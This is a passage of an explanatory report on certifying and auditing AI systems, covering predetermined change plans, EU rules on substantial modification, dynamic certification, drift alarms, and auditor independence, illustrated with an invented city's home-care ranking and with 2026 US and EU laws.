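Most manufacturers don't use the plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that a later research letter covering 2023 to 2025 also found that most manufacturers didn't use them, and called this a missed opportunity. Some manufacturers may not intend any major changes. The counts also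 don't show whether devices with plans stay safer than devices without them.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one update made under a plan to Fibresolve. This software helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The retrained version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original device, on patients whose data was not used in the retraining. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a set margin, for subgroups of patients.

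Keeping the original targets matters. If a manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, and allowed it to be one percentage point worse, performance could fall by eight points over eight updates without any update failing.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment by their providers before sale, and a new assessment after any substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

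For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, the Act does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. In the invented city, quarterly retraining by a documented method would probably be exempt, but using the ranking to decide which existing clients should lose their care would not, because that is a new purpose.

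The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but in the EU there may be no outside reviewer. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) analysed the European Commission's original proposal, which let many providers assess their own systems. The final Act kept self-assessment for most high-risk uses that don't fall under existing product-safety law, including decisions about public services. The home-care vendor would therefore judge for itself whether its change was substantial. Mökander and colleagues wanted stronger safeguards for such internal checks, and verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts. Whether a change "affects compliance" is still very open to argument.

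Where an outside certifier is involved, the Act limits certificates to four or five years, depending on the type of system. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the certifier must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. Withdrawal requires a decision by the certifier, whereas a certificate lapses automatically when its term ends or, if it is written that way, when a validity condition fails.

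### Dynamic certification

Plans work only for changes that somebody can predict. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that certifiers keep revising what they permit. A dynamic certificate lists permitted pairs of a use and a context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb. The certifier adds or removes pairs as evidence comes in. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this to how the FDA approves a drug for a narrow use and widens the approval as studies accumulate.

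Their testing has three stages, and developers can return to an earlier one whenever they learn something new:

- **Early-phase testing** takes place in the laboratory. Developers model the system and its surroundings mathematically and look for failures, if possible before they build anything.
- **Transitional testing** puts the system into realistic but controlled conditions, including deliberately hard ones, to find where it fails.
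- **Confirmatory testing** lets people use the system in the permitted contexts while the developers monitor it. One aim is to find out whether the system's idea of success matches its users' idea.

In one example, a drone delivers parcels while a delivery robot drives around below. The drone loses its wireless connection with probability *p*₁ and must then land wherever it is. It reconnects with probability *p*₂. Landing where the robot is counts as a crash. A program calculates the best way to fly and the probability of delivering the parcel without a crash.

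At first the designer knows little about the connection and assumes that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal. Under that assumption, the drone succeeds at least about 93 per cent of the time. If later flights show that the two probabilities differ, the designer recalculates with the model and might then allow the drone to fly only where *p*₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit, but a city might not, because concrete buildings block the signal. The maker could then fit a better radio or ask for more signal towers. It could also have the drone land only on rooftops. In the model, this prevents crashes whatever the two probabilities are, but the drone may wait a long time for the robot to move.

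The limit on *p*₁ is a good validity condition because anyone with the flight logs can check it. But the evidence for the approach is still limited. The 93 per cent comes from a small grid with one drone and one robot, and a failure rate of up to 7 per cent would be hard to accept over a real street. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that they don't need huge models because testing covers what a partial model leaves out. The approach therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests. If the model leaves out cyclists, for example, someone has to think of testing the drone near one.

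*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) stresses that it must be possible to reduce a system's permissions as well as extend them. A drone might first be allowed to fly in the countryside by day, later gain permission to fly at night, and then lose that permission if its performance declines. The home-care certifier could likewise approve the ranking first for applicants with physical disabilities, and extend the approval to people with dementia only when the ranking works for them.

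### Continuous assurance

AI systems may change within days, so *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that audits of large AI companies time each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review new releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would continuously track the systems' settings and live behaviour.

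Each certificate would name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the system, and define what counts as a material change. Any such change would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until an auditor completed a review. A public tracker could show each certificate's current status so that buyers would know if it had lapsed. Information security and aviation already use similar principles.

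It is difficult to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should trigger recertification. If the trigger is too sensitive, the certificate will be under review most of the time, and buyers will learn to ignore its status. A trigger that isn't sensitive enough will leave the certificate in force after the evidence for it no longer applies to the system.

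### A drift alarm and its two errors

Drift is a gradual change in the data a system receives or in how well it works. A simple alarm compares recent data with the data used in the tests. For a share, such as the proportion of applicants who have just left hospital, the formula is

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *p* is the share among the latest *n* applicants and *p*₀ is the share in the test files. The result is the number of standard errors between the two.

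In the invented city, *p*₀ is 20 per cent and about 192 people apply each week. One week, 52 of them (27.1 per cent) have just left hospital, so *z* is about 2.5. Whether the alarm sounds depends on the city's setting. A low setting causes false alarms in weeks that are unusual only by chance, while a high setting causes the city to miss real changes. The table compares two settings over a 13-week quarter.

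| The alarm sounds when | Chance of a false alarm if the share stays at 20% | Chance of missing a rise to 25% for the whole quarter |
|---|---|---|
| *z* is above 2 | 28% | 0.1% |
| *z* is above 3 | 2% | 23% |

The city can reduce both errors by waiting longer. If it checks four weeks' applications together and sets the alarm at 3, the chance of a false alarm falls below 1 per cent and the chance of missing the rise falls to about 3 per cent. But the alarm can't sound until the four weeks are up.

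This alarm monitors only one field on the form. It would not go off if the city began to pay for help at night, because the applications would look the same. The share might also rise without making the ranking any worse. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation, and only the findings of that investigation should affect the certificate.

### Whether the April retraining ends the certificate

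The certifier writes three validity conditions for the home-care ranking. The results for April are invented too.

| Condition | What the assessor finds in April |
|---|---|
| **Only the training records change.** The target, input fields, training method and explanation screen stay the same, and at least 99% of live scores match a sealed copy of the current release. | Only the records have changed, and all 500 live scores match. |
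| **Each release still meets the claims.** It finds at least 60 of the 100 costliest applicants in files kept out of training, after allowing for chance. It also gives the same answers as the January release to at least 98% of questions like those in the caseworkers' quiz. | It finds 71, which supports a figure of at least 62. It gives the same answer to 98.7% of the questions. |
| **The applicants and rules stay similar.** The city pays for the same kinds of care, and no drift alarm goes unexplained. | The rules are the same. The alarm sounded once, because a hospital had cleared a backlog, and the share soon returned to normal. |

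The April retraining doesn't end the certificate. The certifier adds the new release to it, with the date and the results.

Under the 98 per cent rule, the city does not have to repeat the quiz every quarter. The January results supported the claim that caseworkers predict at least 82 per cent of answers correctly, and the threshold is 80. If the April release changes 2 per cent of the right answers, caseworkers will still reach 80 even if they get every changed answer wrong. The assessor can measure how many answers changed by running both releases on thousands of questions, without quizzing caseworkers. She should always compare the new release with the January one, because four releases that each changed 2 per cent of the answers could together change 8 per cent, which would lower the supported figure to 74.

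If the two releases had agreed on only 96 per cent of the questions, the certifier would have suspended the intelligibility part until caseworkers retook the quiz. The city could have gone back to the January release in the meantime.

Changing the software's prediction target would void the whole certificate. If the vendor trained the software to predict nurses' judgments of need instead of costs, the existing evidence would only show that it pursued its old objective. But the ranking failed the adequacy test because of its target, so the change most likely to help the woman with dementia would also void the certificate. The city could remove this disincentive for the vendor by agreeing in the contract to pay for the new assessment.

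## Choosing a certifier and checking its independence

Suppose the home-care vendor drops cost as its target, trains the software to predict nurses' judgments of need, and applies for a new certificate. Several firms offer to assess the ranking, each under a different scheme. The city has to work out what it could learn from each certificate and whether it can trust the firm that issues it.

### What existing certificates attest

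A certificate can cover an organisation or a product. The British Standards Institution (BSI) writes standards and also sells certification. On 14 October 2026 it announced three product schemes, which Biometric Update describes in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The table compares these schemes with four others.

| Scheme | What it covers | What a good result attests | Properties it touches |
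|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | The organisation runs its AI work under a management system that meets the standard | None directly |
| BSI, high-risk biometric AI | A product, such as software that recognises emotions | For now, readiness for the EU's own assessment | The same as the EU AI Act |
| BSI, language-model performance | A finished application, such as a chatbot | How well it scores on qualities such as correctness, factual consistency and relevance | Pursuit of the objective, in part |
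| BSI, AI risk management | A product | The maker identifies, controls and manages the product's risks | None directly |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A product | The product meets criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Intelligibility |
| Singapore's AI Verify | A product | No certificate, only a report of tests and process checks that the company can run itself | Intelligibility and adaptability |
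| EU AI Act conformity assessment | A high-risk product | The product meets the Act's requirements | All three, in part |

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for AI, as ISO 9001 is for quality. A certified organisation has policies, gives named people responsibility and reviews its risks. The home-care vendor could have held this certificate when it chose cost as its target. It could have recorded the decision and reviewed it every year, and the ranking would still have left 450 of the neediest 1,000 applicants without a place.

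BSI's risk-management scheme names a product but examines how its maker handles risk. It draws on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and on ISO/IEC 23894, a standard for AI risk. Successful makers receive a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust. BSI checks a chatbot's answers only under its language-model scheme, but a buyer who sees the mark on a chatbot might assume that BSI had checked them. The language-model scheme tests the finished application with its prompts, data and filters, which avoids the mistake of testing a model alone.

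The biometric scheme is a pilot. BSI wants to become a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU country to carry out outside assessments under the AI Act. Until then it can only help companies prepare for those assessments. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited BSI's competitor DEKRA in March for the same three kinds of biometric system, but DEKRA hasn't announced a designation either. An assessor can therefore be accredited and still be unable to issue the certificate that the law requires.

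The AI Act comes closest to covering all three properties. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. It must be robust, and people must be able to oversee and stop it. Its technical documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise for. But the Act sets no score for any of these requirements, and the home-care vendor could have met the documentation requirement by writing "the cost of care".

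No scheme in the table certifies that an objective is adequate, which is the test the ranking failed. The city would do better to write its own claims and hire one of these firms to assess them, since a certifier can attest to a single claim. It should also be sceptical of the firms' sales material. BSI, which sells validation, cites research by the pollster FocalData in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. That finding is about trust and doesn't show that validated tools work better.

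### What the law requires as of December 2026

None of the measures below makes a developer reach a particular score for intelligibility, adaptability or alignment of objectives.

| Measure | Timing | Whom it binds | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Criteria for verifiers due by 1 January 2028 | The state agency, and verifiers that apply. No developer has to hire one | Risks, by metrics that each verifier proposes |
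| California, AB 1405 | Register of auditors due by 1 January 2029 | Auditors, who must then register | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue over $500 million | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems, most of which assess themselves | The Act's requirements |
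| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | The signatories' safety practices |

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce the texts of California's two laws, which date from September 2026. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and metrics. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as evidence but doesn't decide the case.

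Earlier drafts of SB 813 went further than the enacted law. Under one, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, another would have had a commission set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", with criteria for assessing robustness, among other things. That is the closest California came to requiring a measure of adaptability, and the enacted law doesn't include it.

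From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California to register first. Such an audit examines internal controls, processes or systems, so it might confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its explanations without showing that anybody understands them. The law's most useful rule for buyers is that the audit report must describe its limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The report goes to the developer, though, so a buyer may have to ask for it.

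Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory, and DLA Piper (2026) calls it the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines the framework to be audited as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects the framework must address, such as risk assessment, cybersecurity and internal governance. The list doesn't include intelligibility, adaptability or alignment by name, though a developer might discuss alignment under one of the headings. The law doesn't apply to the home-care vendor, which is far too small.

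An audit against a company's own framework is only as strict as that framework. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a similar arrangement for privacy. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its practices against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the period it covered. Illinois law provides some protection against this by prescribing the subjects a framework must cover. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, developers must also publish a summary and a redacted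 report within 30 days.

The EU's requirements are the most detailed, but a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus has delayed them. For listed high-risk uses, such as decisions about public services, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in products already covered by safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028. The home-care vendor could therefore sell its ranking to a European city for another year before the requirements apply.

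The White House accord is the only one of the five that mentions something close to alignment of objectives. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the pledge with assessments of very different rigour. Her objection is sound, although her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules.

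### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

A certifier that depends on a vendor for its income has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from audits of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain plants had to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could lose the client.

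Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly picked about half of the plants for a new system, which made several changes at once:

- **Random assignment.** The plant no longer chose its auditor.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund instead of negotiating one with the plant.
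- **Back-checks.** Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty between auditors can't fully explain the improvement.

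Pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the plants under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The fall is modest, but it is the most important result, because an accurate report is of little use if nobody acts on it.

The experiment doesn't show which change helped most, because the plants got all the changes together. A regulator that copied only the central fund might see a much smaller effect. The system may also be harder to apply to AI. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but in the invented city even two teams of nurses agree on only 850 of the neediest 1,000 applicants. An inspector who repeated the adequacy test would have to allow for that disagreement before faulting the first assessor. She would also need the sealed copy of the release, since the vendor might have replaced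 the software by then.

Back-checks could still deter false certification cheaply. If an inspector repeats a random fifth of a certifier's assessments, and the certifier has issued ten false certificates, the chance of repeating at least one of those ten assessments is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

Under California's AB 1405, auditors may not assess their own work or discuss taking a job with the developer during the audit. Anyone who had a material role at the developer in the matter under audit in the previous 12 months may not work on the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law doesn't. California's SB 813 allows verifiers to charge the developer market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

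Neither law requires random assignment, central payment or back-checks. Even if a developer can't tie this year's fee to the result, it can hire a different auditor next year, and the current one will know that. The pressure to please the developer is greater on small firms. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate.

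Paying assessors centrally would still leave them under some pressure, because they also depend on AI companies for access. METR took no payment for its inquiry into OpenAI's agents, but it still considered outsiders' future access when writing. NPR describes a lopsided power dynamic between evaluators and AI companies in the absence of uniform rules. A legal right of access would help reduce the pressure that comes from needing access.

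### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating agencies

People who want private verifiers disagree about whether competition between them would make them better or more lenient. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verification organisations. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues against the proposal, which he summarises like this:

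1. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes.
2. It licenses private organisations to verify that AI systems meet them.
3. Developers choose whether to take part. Those that do must get a certificate from a licensed verifier, and in return they gain partial protection from lawsuits.
4. A verifier that fails to ensure the outcomes can lose its licence.

By Scholl's account, Freedman thinks this would separate technical facts from political decisions, with elected governments deciding how much risk is acceptable and experts measuring it. Competition would also give verifiers a reason to invent better tests. In the invented city, the council similarly sets the tolerable figure and the assessor measures the overlap.

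Scholl doubts that the facts would stay separate, and points out that evidence of vaccines' safety has not kept vaccines out of politics. His main argument is a comparison with credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to grade the bundles. If an employee of one agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval, as licensed verifiers would, but they had little reason to be strict. Strictness lost them business immediately, while any penalty was years away and never large enough to threaten them.

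A defender of licensing could reply that a verifier would lose its licence, and that a bad reputation would drive away clients. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost its clients after it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Scholl acknowledges that case but thinks it is a poor guide. Governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed, its accountants faced a fine of just $745,000. A state with only three licensed AI verifiers might be equally reluctant to close one.

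Suppose five certifiers can assess the home-care ranking, and one is lenient enough to pass it despite its poor objective. A vendor that can choose its certifier will eventually find the lenient one, just as repeated attempts at a test make a lucky pass more likely. If an outside body assigns the certifier at random and every result counts, the vendor has a one in five chance of getting the lenient one.

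Scholl objects that random assignment destroys the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. If verifiers receive clients by lottery, a better method wins them no extra business. This is a real drawback, but judging by Gujarat, it may be acceptable where the tests already exist, since the auditors there didn't need to invent a new way of measuring soot. For AI, the state could assign routine assessments at random and fund research into better tests separately. The think tank interface has proposed that the EU and its member states support assessors through competitions, grants and other funding, which could pay for such research.

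Buyers may not demand strict checks either. Scholl observes that people who buy a building want it to meet the fire code, but some buyers of AI might see light checks as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. The city has a reason to want strict checks, since its councillors answer to applicants. An advertising agency that buys a chatbot to draft slogans has much less reason, because if the chatbot's model contributes to a disaster, most of the harm will fall on other people.

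Unlike the scheme Scholl criticizes, the law California enacted gives certified developers no presumption in court. They therefore gain less from a lenient certificate, but they also have less reason to seek certification at all. The comparison with rating agencies still applies in one respect, because developers can choose their verifier.

### Who checks the certifier

If buyers can't judge a certifier's work, someone else must do it for them. After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can discipline them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar board for AI audits. The two California laws provide a weaker form of this oversight. The state agency will be able to suspend or end a verifier's designation for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or cybersecurity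 lapses. It will also take complaints about registered auditors, whose employees may report misconduct without retaliation.

In Europe, interface wants the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, to accredit and actively oversee the evaluators of general-purpose models. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on the subject. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* identifies problems in the British market with quality, skills, access to information and innovation. An oversight body could help directly with quality and skills, but it could help with access to information only if it had legal power over developers.

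AI auditors have also tried to organise as a profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) examines whether professional status would improve AI assurance. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) covers the launch of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which planned a code of conduct, training and eventually a certification programme. One of the association's principles is that auditors should be accountable to the public or a regulator and have no financial ties to the companies they examine. Its founders included the heads of two auditing firms, BABL AI and Eticas Consulting, who had useful experience but also a commercial interest in more audits.

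A body that oversees certifiers would need criteria for good assessment, and a report by the US civil-liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) offers several. The group advises starting from the goal of an assessment and asking how independent and how specific it has to be to serve that goal. A vendor that wants to find bugs can use its own staff, but a city that wants to justify its decisions to refused applicants needs an outsider. Narrow questions are good for holding somebody to account, but the group warns against asking them at the expense of broader inquiry. It also wants assessors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined.

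The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. The first draft of SB 813 illustrates the last of these risks, since a certificate based on poor tests would still have helped the developer in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still hard to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to. This problem would remain even if oversight caught every assessor who ran a test badly.

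Even an independent and critical report may change little. In 2018, Facebook (now Meta) asked outsiders to audit its record on civil rights. Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, led the audit. The German Marshall Fund describes the final report, published in 2020, as damning. The auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But Facebook had not agreed beforehand to meet any standard, and nobody could make it act on the findings. Its chief operating officer promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all. A contract can prevent this. The home-care city, for example, could refuse to pay for the ranking until it passes.

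### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

Unlike the newer laws, this one prescribes a measure. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.21/0.30, or 0.70. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and go on using the tool. The ratio does not measure whether candidates understand the tool, whether it works when conditions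 change, or whether it picks people who can do the job.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 student investigators to look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (4.6 per cent of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3 per cent). The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has one that it considers exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance.

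The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

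The Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that the scope of New York's law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Weak enforcement probably contributed. Auditors in Gujarat knew that somebody would repeat a fifth of their readings, while employers in New York could reasonably expect that nobody would check. Illinois avoids New York's problem with scope, because its law identifies developers by their revenue and the computing power used to train their models. Whether Illinois will enforce its law more effectively will become clear only from 2028.

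### Questions to ask before relying on a certificate

Biometric Update suggests that buyers ask what the certificate assesses, against which requirements, who performed the assessment, and what recognition the certificate has. The home-care city needs more detail than that:

- **Does the certificate cover the product or the company?** If it covers the company, the city still has no evidence about the ranking.
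- **Which release and settings did the assessor test?** The city should compare them with the software on its caseworkers' screens.
- **What did the assessor measure, and what was the pass mark?** "Meets our framework" isn't enough unless the framework contains a measure and a threshold.
- **Who chose the objective, and did anybody test whether it is adequate?** If not, the certificate may describe software that is very good at predicting the wrong thing.
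- **Who picked the test cases, and could the vendor have seen them?** The answer should name the source of the files and the people they came from.
- **What access did the assessor have, and what did she take on trust?** For a large developer, an AI Assurance Level would partly answer this. The city should also ask for the section of the report on limitations.
- **Who chose the assessor, who paid her, and what else does her firm sell to the vendor?** A firm that helped to design the vendor's controls shouldn't assess them.
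- **Has any other assessor examined the ranking?** The vendor should disclose every attempt, including those it abandoned.
- **Could the assessor publish a bad result?** The city should read the contract, because a vendor that can suppress the report will show only good ones.
- **Who has accredited the certifier, and for what?** Accreditation to certify management systems doesn't show that a firm can test software.
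- **When does the certificate lapse, and who would tell the city?** The city should know the validity conditions and where to check whether they still hold.
- **What happens if the certificate turns out to be false?** The certifier might owe the city money, lose its accreditation or suffer no consequences at all.
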